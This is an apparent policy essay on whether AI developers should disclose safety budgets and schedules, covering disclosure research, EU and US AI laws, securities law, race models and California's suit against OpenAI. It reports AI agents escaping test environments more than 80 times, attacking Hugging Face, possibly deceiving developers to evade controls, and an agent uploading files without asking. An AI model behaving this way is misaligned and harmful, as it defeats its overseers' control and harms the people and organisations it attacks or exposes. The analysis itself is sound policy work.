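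Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than estimators who didn't know about it. Cain and his colleagues thought that disclosure had made the advisers feel free to exaggerate, since they had given fair warning, and had also encouraged them to exaggerate more to offset the discount they expected.

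A developer could react in the same way. After it warns users that the agent leaks files, its managers may feel that anyone who still uses the agent has accepted the risk, and they may treat the repair as less urgent.

But the advisers in this experiment couldn't get rid of their conflict of interest. In the three experiments in Sunita Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, and having to disclose it led many of them to refuse it. The developer of the leaking agent is like these advisers, because it can fix the flaw. A duty to warn might therefore speed up the repair, especially if the developer has to repeat the warning every month until the flaw is gone.

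For years, restaurant hygiene grades were the standard example of successful disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants large letter grades to display to customers. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), compared the county with the rest of California. They found that inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent, customers' spending became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent.

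Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the last result in 2019, with more years of hospital data and new data on reported illnesses. They found that an exceptionally large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades came in, so admissions were unusually high at the start and would have fallen anyway. Nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement, so the fall in admissions is not good evidence that grade cards kept people out of hospital.

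Inspection scores also rose, though inspectors may have raised some restaurants' scores just enough to earn an A. Similarly, an AI developer can improve a safety score without preventing any leaks, so a hospital should ask how many files its AI agent leaked this month.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the broadest case against compulsory disclosure in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book. They argue that people get far too many notices to read and often lack the background to understand the ones they do read. Many don't want to make the decision at all. Lawmakers keep adding disclosures anyway because they are cheap and meet little opposition, and a new disclosure can take the place of a rule that would have protected people.

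This critique is a serious problem for the argument from informed choice. The student with the tax papers has already clicked through dozens of terms and warnings this year, and a developer that could switch off uploads shouldn't be allowed to send her another warning instead. The critique is much weaker against a notice to Services Australia, which employs people to read reports of security flaws and acted on this one within days.

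A notice can still be useful when few people read it. Richard Craswell, a law professor, argued in 2013 that some disclosures are meant to help buyers choose among existing products, while others are meant to push sellers to improve them. A notice can push sellers to improve even if only journalists and a few large customers read it.

The closest evidence to the leaking agent comes from American state laws that require companies to tell people about data breaches. States adopted these laws in different years, which let Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compare states before and after. In a 2011 study, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 per cent. People may have watched their accounts more carefully, or companies may have guarded data better to avoid sending notices. Either way, the benefit was small, and a developer that could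 prevent the leaks shouldn't count on notices to prevent much of the harm.

### Which notices people can act on

| Recipient | Notice they can use | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital that buys the agent | Flaw notice at once, then a notice of each leak | Keep patients' files away from the agent, and tell the patients affected |
| Free user | One line about the flaw when attaching a file | Leave the file out |
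| Patient | Incident notice, through the hospital | Ask for the file's removal and watch for fraud |
| Organisation that a model has broken into | Incident notice within a day or two, with updates | Close the gap and change passwords |
| Lawmakers, journalists and researchers | Plan notice, with yearly counts of incidents | Question the delay, compare developers and propose rules |

Most individuals can do little with a plan notice. The patient can't speed up the repair by learning that two engineers are working on it. But the notice is useful to people who can hold the developer accountable for its choices, and the patient benefits if they press for an earlier date.

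Notifying individuals achieves almost nothing for the largest risks. If a developer told everyone on Earth that its model might help someone make a biological weapon, and that better safeguards were six months away, hardly anyone could make themselves safer. A public health agency could prepare, and a government could ask the developer to hold the model back, but only if they learned of the risk before the release.

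## What the law makes developers disclose

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law on the most capable AI models, but none requires a developer to publish a safety budget or a list of safety goals with target dates. The laws mostly require developers to disclose criteria, such as which capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards those capabilities call for. Older laws on companies, share sales and consumer protection can also require a developer to disclose parts of a plan, or penalise it for lying about one.

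The table gives the position in December 2026. As before, "not checked" means unknown.

| Rule | Status | Budget, schedule or criteria? | Who receives it | If a statement is false or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Optional way to meet the AI Act, which the EU can enforce since August 2026 | Criteria, and forecasts of when riskier models will arrive; adequate resources, but no published budget | EU AI Office; summaries for the public in some cases | Under the Act, fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
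| California SB 53 | In force | Criteria, for catastrophic risks | The public; a state office for incidents and internal use | Up to $1m per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; auditors must register from 2029 | None | – | Developers don't have to be audited |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Criteria, for severe risks | The public; the state for incidents | Up to $1m, then up to $3m for repeats |
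| Illinois SB 315 | Not checked | Provides for audits; the rest not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | None reported | None reported outside the company and its auditor | No legal penalty |
| US securities law | In force | Any part that is material to investors | Investors, and through them the public | Investors' lawsuits and action by the regulator |
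| Delaware public benefit law | In force | Objectives and measures that the board chooses | Stockholders | No set fine |

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act gives extra duties to developers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning harm on a scale that could affect people across the EU. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to meet those duties. Developers can follow the code or show in some other way that they comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. The Act's rules have covered new models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not demand information, inspect models or order recalls until 2 August 2026.

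The code comes closer to regulating safety budgets than any of the American laws. It requires developers to give the people who manage their risks enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the job, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. But this requirement doesn't make them disclose how much they spend. A developer could assign two engineers to a serious risk, decide that two were enough, and publish nothing about it. The Commission could ask for the number, but it would find it hard to judge whether two were enough without figures from other developers.

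The code also requires a partial schedule. In its framework, a developer has to estimate when it expects to have a model in a higher risk tier than its current ones, and describe the safeguards that each tier needs. If it expects to reach the next tier in March 2027, and that tier requires an isolated network, then the network is due by March, even though the developer never gave a date for it. A regulator could compare that implied deadline with the developer's progress.

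Developers give the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, their framework and a report on each model, but the public mostly can't read these documents. Developers publish summaries only if the summaries are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information first.

A fine of three per cent of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. A developer risks this kind of fine if it gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information. If it misleads its customers in a blog post, they would usually have to rely on consumer law.

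### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), these large developers must publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a capability could be catastrophic, which safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it widely in-house. Readers therefore learn something about which risks the developer watches for and what would stop a release, but not which known flaws it repairs first, what the repairs cost or when they will be finished.

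The law also covers only catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control. The file-leaking agent falls far short of this standard. Emotional dependence doesn't qualify either, however many people it hurts, because it isn't a single incident.

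An older law, the federal health-privacy law HIPAA, may cover the leak. It requires a contractor that handles patients' files for a hospital to tell the hospital about a breach within 60 days of discovering it, and the hospital has to tell the patients. If the developer is such a contractor, the patient would get a notice of the breach, but nobody would have to tell the patient that the flaw will stay unfixed for nine months.

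#### Changing the framework

A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is an improvement on 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its security standard shortly before releasing the first model it applied to. But the justification can still come too late to affect a release. A developer could relax a safeguard on 1 May, release the model on 10 May and publish its reasons on 31 May.

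SB 53 is meant to make developers more open, but the duty to comply with the framework it requires gives them a reason to leave out dates and amounts, the parts of a plan that outsiders could check most easily. If Anthropic put "isolated network by 30 September" into its framework, a missed date could become a violation. The legal risk is much lower if it keeps the date in a separate list of revisable goals, so a cautious lawyer would advise any developer to keep such details out of the framework.

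The legislature could fix this by requiring developers to set dates but penalising them only if they fail to report and explain a delay. Developers could then set ambitious dates without being penalised for missing them.

#### Who sees the reports

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases a new model, and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include all of this in a system card, so the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory.

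Developers give much of the other information only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

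Few of the incidents of 2026 clearly meet the definition. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face might count if the agents used deception to get past OpenAI's controls. The intrusion into the Medicare portal probably wouldn't count.

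The public can't obtain incident reports through California's public-records law, although the state may share them with other governments. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. These would help a legislator see whether incidents were becoming more common, but wouldn't help a hospital choose between two developers.

The law also bars developers from punishing employees who work on the risk of critical incidents for telling the state attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. One of these employees could report that managers had moved half the safety team to a product launch, if the move created such a danger. An engineer on another team who noticed the same thing would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

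#### False statements

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also can't mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

OpenAI made its 2023 compute pledge long before this law. If a developer made the same pledge today, the ban would probably apply, because the pledge would describe how the developer manages the risk of losing control of a model. But a broken promise isn't automatically a false statement. The state would need to show that the developer never meant to keep the promise, or that it later claimed to be on course when it wasn't. If the wording were as loose as OpenAI's, the developer could offer several interpretations that made everything it said true.

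The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company of this size would probably worry more about the embarrassment of losing such a case than about the penalty.

### Audit laws, New York and the Accord

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to get an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, said that the industry couldn't be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, whose headline overstates what the laws require.

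AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 if they check whether a company's AI controls comply with California law. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved verifiers, and a developer that gets an audit may reduce its liability for harm. Newsom later ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and to consider placing verifiers inside frontier companies.

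These laws could make a published plan more believable, but they don't require developers to publish one. An auditor checking compliance with SB 53 will compare the developer's conduct with its framework, so the audit won't cover a budget unless the framework contains one. The audits in Illinois's SB 315 would have the same gap unless the developer first had to write down a budget or schedule.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that it would require large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

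The White House Accord has a broader membership but no legal force. Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, and Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. Nobody can sue a company simply for ignoring the accord or any other voluntary safety promise, but if the company falsely told customers it was complying, a state could treat the claim as deceptive advertising.

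### What investors are entitled to know

Securities law covers more subjects than SB 53 but serves a narrower group, investors. A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors what is material to them. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts decide whether a possible event is material by considering both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

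The leaking agent would matter little under that test. Even if a company of Anthropic's size had to pay for the $50 million of harm assumed earlier, that would be about 0.3 per cent of one quarter's revenue. The company would probably have to tell investors only if the leaks threatened something bigger, such as a contract with a major customer.

The risk of a catastrophe is different because any investor would want to know about it. A 1 per cent chance of an accident that destroys a company worth $1.5 trillion is an expected loss of $15 billion. But the judgement-proof problem arises here too. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so the test doesn't count any harm beyond that.

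A safety budget could be material too, for instance if the company doubled it and profits fell. Small budgets are easier to leave out of disclosures, although they would most worry the people at risk.

The law is stricter about misleading statements than about silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't break the main anti-fraud rule, but a half-truth can. A listed developer that publishes no safety budget therefore faces little legal risk under that rule. One that announces "20 per cent of our compute goes to safety", without mentioning that most of it is used for content moderation, could face a lawsuit if investors relied on the figure. Buyers in a public offering have stronger rights, and can also sue if the prospectus omits something the rules required.

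Federal law is more lenient about dates. Except in a first public offering, it generally protects a listed company's forecasts and plans if the company labels them as forecasts or plans and warns what could go wrong. "We expect to finish by 1 July, but may be delayed" is much safer than "we will finish by 1 July". As with SB 53, the company has a legal reason to prefer forecasts to commitments.

These suits are also open only to investors. A patient whose file the agent leaked has no claim under securities law unless they bought shares, even if the developer lied about the agent in its prospectus.

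### Delaware's statement to stockholders

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires them to give their stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how well they have promoted their public benefit and the best interests of the people their conduct materially affects. This is the only rule here that makes a company report on the interests of affected people in general, including those harmed in small ways.

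The statement has four parts:

1. the objectives that the board has set for promoting those interests;
2. the standards it has adopted to measure progress;
3. facts, based on those standards, about whether the company met the objectives;
4. an assessment of its success.

A board could turn this into something close to a safety schedule by setting the objective "reduce unrequested uploads from one in a thousand jobs to one in a million by December 2027". It would later have to report the actual rate. But Delaware lets the board decide both how to measure progress and what counts as success, so it could instead choose the objective "advance the responsible use of AI" and measure progress by the number of papers its staff published.

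The statement goes to stockholders, not the public, unless the company's charter or bylaws say otherwise. The charter or bylaws can also require more frequent statements or an outside standard. In a listed company the restriction matters less, because anyone who buys one Anthropic share, including a journalist, becomes a stockholder. It is still odd that a patient must buy a share in the developer to be sure of receiving its report on how it treats patients.

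### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

#### What the state alleges

The central allegation in California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that the attack was the predictable result of a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could break out of, with safeguards deliberately removed and without proper oversight.

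He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it broke its own internal policies and kept testing after signs that the agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told the company.

Bonta says that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The House members led by Greg Casar had asked the company for a similar count in September. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the number comes from OpenAI's own reports and doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered his subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted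 copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

#### The legal basis and the remedy

Bonta relies on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading claims. The law of public nuisance covers conduct that harms a whole community or a large number of people, such as polluting a town's air from a factory.

The nuisance claim is in effect an externality argument. California argues in its Attorney General's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. The state doesn't need to show that members of the public bought anything from OpenAI.

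California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models, and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each victim of a misleading claim. If a court counted a million victims, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

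Other states can seek more per violation. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over the safety of ChatGPT, partly under its deceptive practices law, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Eight more states sued in October over alleged harm to users. These consumer laws carry the most powerful penalties American states have for false safety claims, because the laws cover ordinary harms as well as catastrophes and the penalties can add up quickly.

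#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since July by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and setting up a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would keep doing so.

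OpenAI has a reasonable point about other labs, since several have disclosed similar incidents, but this would not excuse a misleading statement if the state can prove one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company had also called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend "significantly more" on stopping misaligned behaviour. It gave no amount, so a court would find it hard to say whether OpenAI had kept the promise.

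To prove that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, the state will probably want to know how many people and chips the company assigned to containment, when it planned to fix the weaknesses it knew about, and what it worked on instead. No disclosure law required OpenAI to publish any of this, but a court can order it to hand over the documents. If the two sides settle first, the public may never see them.

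## Reasons to keep plans confidential

If a court orders OpenAI to hand over its containment plans, the company will probably ask the judge to seal parts of them. Some of its reasons could be good, since a list of missing defences would help an attacker and a detailed compute budget would help a rival. But each reason for secrecy applies to only some entries in a plan, and usually only for a limited time.

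### Security

Publishing a safety schedule could help thieves steal a model's weights. Suppose the developer of the file-leaking agent plans to protect its weights by blocking outgoing traffic from its second data centre by 1 June and requiring hardware keys for administrators by 1 September. A thief who read this schedule would learn which weaknesses to exploit and how long they might remain. Whoever stole the model could then run it without the developer's safeguards, so publishing the schedule could hurt the people it is meant to protect.

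The risk of helping attackers is a reason to withhold where the gaps in a developer's safeguards are, what they are, and the order in which the developer will fix them. It isn't a reason to withhold how many engineers are working on them, or that the developer has finished 25 of 40 planned improvements, because an attacker would still have to find the other 15. It is also a weaker reason when attackers would find the gap by themselves, since secrecy then mostly keeps customers from knowing about it.

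Security researchers already limit how long they keep flaws secret. Google's Project Zero team normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI developer may need longer to build an isolated network, and publishing its security gaps before the work is finished would put the public at risk from thieves. For slow work like this, the developer could publish that part of its plan once the work is done, and a regulator could decide whether to keep it secret if the work is overdue.

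### Trade secrets

Rivals can combine a developer's harmless-looking figures to work out one it has not published. If the developer announces that safety research will use 30 million GPU-hours next year, and that this is 5 per cent of its research compute, a rival can calculate that the developer plans to use 600 million GPU-hours for research. The rival can then estimate how large a model the developer could train, and when.

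The developer can avoid this by publishing the share but not the hours. The information also becomes less sensitive once the models trained with that compute are on sale, so a delay of about a year would probably be enough. A listed company has less to protect, because its accounts may already show its total spending on compute, as Anthropic's do.

Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold most other entries. A rival gains almost nothing from knowing that the developer has set a 1 July deadline to stop its agent from leaking files, though it could perhaps use this to win customers.

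### Competition law

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less, and courts can treat an exchange of plans as evidence of such an agreement. Sharing plans about safety carries this risk too. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could likewise use one another's safety budgets to limit competition on safety. If each knew that the others planned to spend 5 per cent, none would feel pressure to spend 6.

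Agreeing to delay new models would be riskier still, and good intentions might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument.

A company takes much less antitrust risk by publishing its own plan to everyone than by sharing it privately with rivals, unless the plan contains an offer to a rival. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of coupon booklets, after its chief executive described on a public call how a price war could end if a competitor cooperated. An AI developer's statement that "We will delay our next model if our main rival does" would be similar, because it also depends on a rival's cooperation.

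The antitrust objection applies to future release dates, prices and conditional offers, but hardly to a count of last year's leaks. US antitrust guidance for health care once treated exchanges of data as generally safe if a third party collected the data from at least five companies and the data were more than three months old. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023, and with so few frontier developers, an average might not hide much about each company's figures anyway. A company that is unsure can ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a proposed exchange.

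### Candour

If the public punishes developers for admitting weaknesses, developers will admit fewer of them. Suppose a developer can publish either an easy goal that it has a 95 per cent chance of meeting or a more useful goal that it has a 60 per cent chance of meeting. If readers treat every miss alike, the developer is eight times as likely to be punished if it publishes the useful goal, because it has a 40 per cent chance of missing that goal and a 5 per cent chance of missing the easy one.

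A frank document can become evidence in a lawsuit, as OpenAI's reports did in California's suit. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may also deter some developers from testing rigorously.

They suggest removing the developer's name from some reports, although readers may guess it from the kind of test. They also propose that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they report in good faith. Finally, they suggest protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. This protection would need limits. A developer shouldn't be worse off for reporting a leak than for hiding it, but the patient should still be able to claim for the leak itself.

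Protecting candour is a good reason to keep early drafts and internal disagreements private, at least until the developer has decided, but it doesn't justify hiding the harm a product does. A hospital that stops using an AI agent because it leaks files is acting sensibly, and the developer's loss of that customer is one of the benefits of disclosure. The objection that disclosure drives customers away also weakens if every developer has to publish the same things, because the most honest developer is no longer the only one whose weaknesses are public.

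### Anthropic's redacted roadmap

Anthropic publishes its roadmap of safety goals with some passages removed. Its reasons include "protecting sensitive IP" and not telling attackers too much about its current protections. The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees receive the full version.

This is a reasonable compromise on security. The public can see that broad security improvements are due by 1 July 2027 and that Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of them, but a thief learns little from that. A developer can also admit a weakness without describing it in detail, as Anthropic did with the physical security of its isolated-network project.

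Employees are the most useful readers of the full version because they can compare it with what happens at work. They are also a risk, since an employee who wanted to steal a model would have the list of missing defences. Anthropic shares the list widely among its staff, which suggests either that it trusts them a great deal or that the redacted passages don't contain its most dangerous secrets.

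One weakness of this arrangement is that everyone on the list of readers belongs to Anthropic or helps to govern it. Even the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, can't tell an outsider such as a hospital what they have read. Anthropic names two reasons for removing material but introduces them with the word "including", so outsiders can't rule out that it also removed something embarrassing. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts external review under risk reports, not under the roadmap. Anthropic could remove much of this doubt by marking each gap "security" or "trade secret" and asking an outsider to confirm the labels.

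### A model in which knowledge makes a race more dangerous

Secrecy could also make the public safer by keeping rivals from knowing how close they are to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

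Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At an enmity of 1, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, how much they cut safety depends on what they know.

**Neither team knows its own capability or the other's.** If a team cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team gains nothing from the cut, so both teams choose full safety.

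When each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that capability. The weakest team cuts safety the most because it is the least likely to win otherwise.

**Both teams know both capabilities.** Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and the follower's is 1.2. The follower could drop all its precautions and score 1.2, so the leader cuts its safety level to 0.3 to match that score. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the follower could overtake it and still have some chance of success. If the capability gap were 1 or more, the leader could take full precautions and still win.

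| What the teams know | Risk when capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2 | Risk when they are 1.5 and 0.4 | Average risk over all possible races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% | 42% |

Knowing more about rivals greatly increases the risk in a close race and reduces it in an uneven one. With these values, the increase outweighs the reduction, so the average risk rises.

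The order can change when the teams are less hostile. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the average risk is 50 per cent when teams know nothing about capabilities, 78 per cent when they know only their own, and 67 per cent when they also know their rivals'. Ignorance is still safest, but AI developers publish test scores and sell the models they tested, so in practice they can now choose only between partial and fuller knowledge.

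Later work is more favorable to openness. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study states racing to use a dangerous military technology, and find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive. Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects in their model too, and rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reviews such models and reports that revealing capabilities reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

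Publishing plans could also lead rivals to take more risks by showing them how far behind they are. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development in a game that could end at any time after the fifth round, and falling behind led them to take more risks. The finding may not fully apply to companies, which have lawyers, investors and reputations that players in a short game don't have, but it is a reason for caution about publishing figures that reveal the exact size of the gap.

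### From capability to safety effort

Armstrong and his colleagues' result concerns knowledge of capability, while a safety-investment plan mostly describes safety effort. A rival would learn almost nothing about the race from the date for repairing a file leak, for example, but the share of compute set aside for safety can reveal how much goes to capability research.

The teams in the model also choose their safety levels once and can't react to each other. Suppose instead that they can, with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 again but an enmity of 0.5. If both take full precautions, the leader wins and the follower gets 0.5. The follower is tempted to cheat, because if it could secretly cut its safety level to just under 0.7, it would win and get almost 0.7.

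If the leader can see the cut and respond, the teams take turns cutting a little more until the leader's safety level falls to 0.6, where the follower no longer gains by cutting further. The follower then loses the race and gets only 0.3, half the leader's safety level. It would have done better not to cut at all, so being able to see safety effort removes the temptation to start.

This works only if the leader can react. If the leader had published a binding promise of full safety and the follower had promised nothing, the follower could have won by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.7. It also fails when enmity is 1, because the follower then gets nothing from the leader's success and so loses nothing by starting a race.

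### Seeing a rival hold back

Some developers say they would slow down if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If they meant it, each company needs assurance that the others are holding back too.

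*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If each can immediately see the other stop, neither goes beyond a definite limit. If the news travels too slowly, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining, because a firm that stops may be overtaken long before its rival notices and responds.

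Faster news doesn't always help, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to stop first. In one numerical example, each firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is the kind that would ever stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods on average, the firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes less than about 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Between those speeds, every equilibrium ends in disaster. The example assumes an extremely dangerous technology and very little trust, so its numbers shouldn't guide policy, but it shows that a modest increase in openness can backfire.

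Firms can slow down and speed up again in a later model, which is closer to what AI developers do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that safety knowledge improves at a steady rate *g*, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and that disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Two values of the risk then matter:

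(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α

Below the lower value, firms can't sustain a safe pace. Above the higher value, a safe pace is stable even if firms hide their progress for a long time. Between the two, either racing or a safe pace can last, and whether the safe pace lasts depends on how soon a firm would discover that its rival had abandoned it.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, for example, the two values are 0.5 and 1. If the risk is a constant 0.75 whenever the leader is ahead of safety, firms will keep to the safe pace only if a secret sprint would be discovered within about 0.27 time units. A racing firm could raise its profit by about 70 per cent in that time if its rival stood still. If a sprint could stay hidden longer, each firm would gain by starting one.

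Openness therefore has opposite effects in the 2013 and 2026 models, largely because firms in the 2026 models can respond to what they see. AI developers release new systems several times a year and constantly adjust to one another, so the 2026 models seem closer to their situation, at least until one company gets an irreversible lead. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need.

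But the two papers by Fudenberg and Koh support openness specifically about how fast each firm is advancing. A rival learns this from the start date of a training run or the compute given to capability research, and hardly at all from a date for better parental controls. Trade secrecy and competition law give developers most reason to withhold those training dates and compute figures. A third party could resolve the conflict by seeing both companies' figures and telling each only whether the other is keeping to the agreed pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator for a similar role.

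Assurance that rivals are holding back also can't remove every reason to go too fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effects of competition for the prize from the effects of discounting the future and of the harm that one firm's risk does to others. Seeing a rival hold back eases the competitive pressure, but a company that cares little about harm to strangers would still go too fast if it had no rivals.

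### Graded release

Each objection applies to different entries in the plan, so a developer can decide entry by entry instead of publishing or withholding the whole plan. The table shows these decisions for a hypothetical plan by the developer of the leaking agent. A regulator sees all six entries at the start.

| Entry in the plan | What the public gets | What stays confidential, and why |
|---|---|---|
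| Stop the agent uploading files without asking by 1 July, with six engineers | The whole entry at once | Nothing |
| Put off work on emotional dependence until next year, because no reliable test exists | The whole entry at once | Nothing |
| Close a gap in the filter for questions about biological weapons by 1 June | The whole entry 90 days after the repair | The gap, until then, because attackers could use it |
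| Use 30 million GPU-hours for safety research, 5 per cent of research compute | The percentage at once | The hours, for a year, because they reveal total research compute |
| Make 40 security improvements, listed by data centre, by 1 December | The number finished, every three months | The list, which only the regulator sees, because it would guide a thief |
| Start training the next model in September, or later if the main rival also waits | Nothing until the developer announces a date | The date and the condition, because of competition law and trade secrecy |

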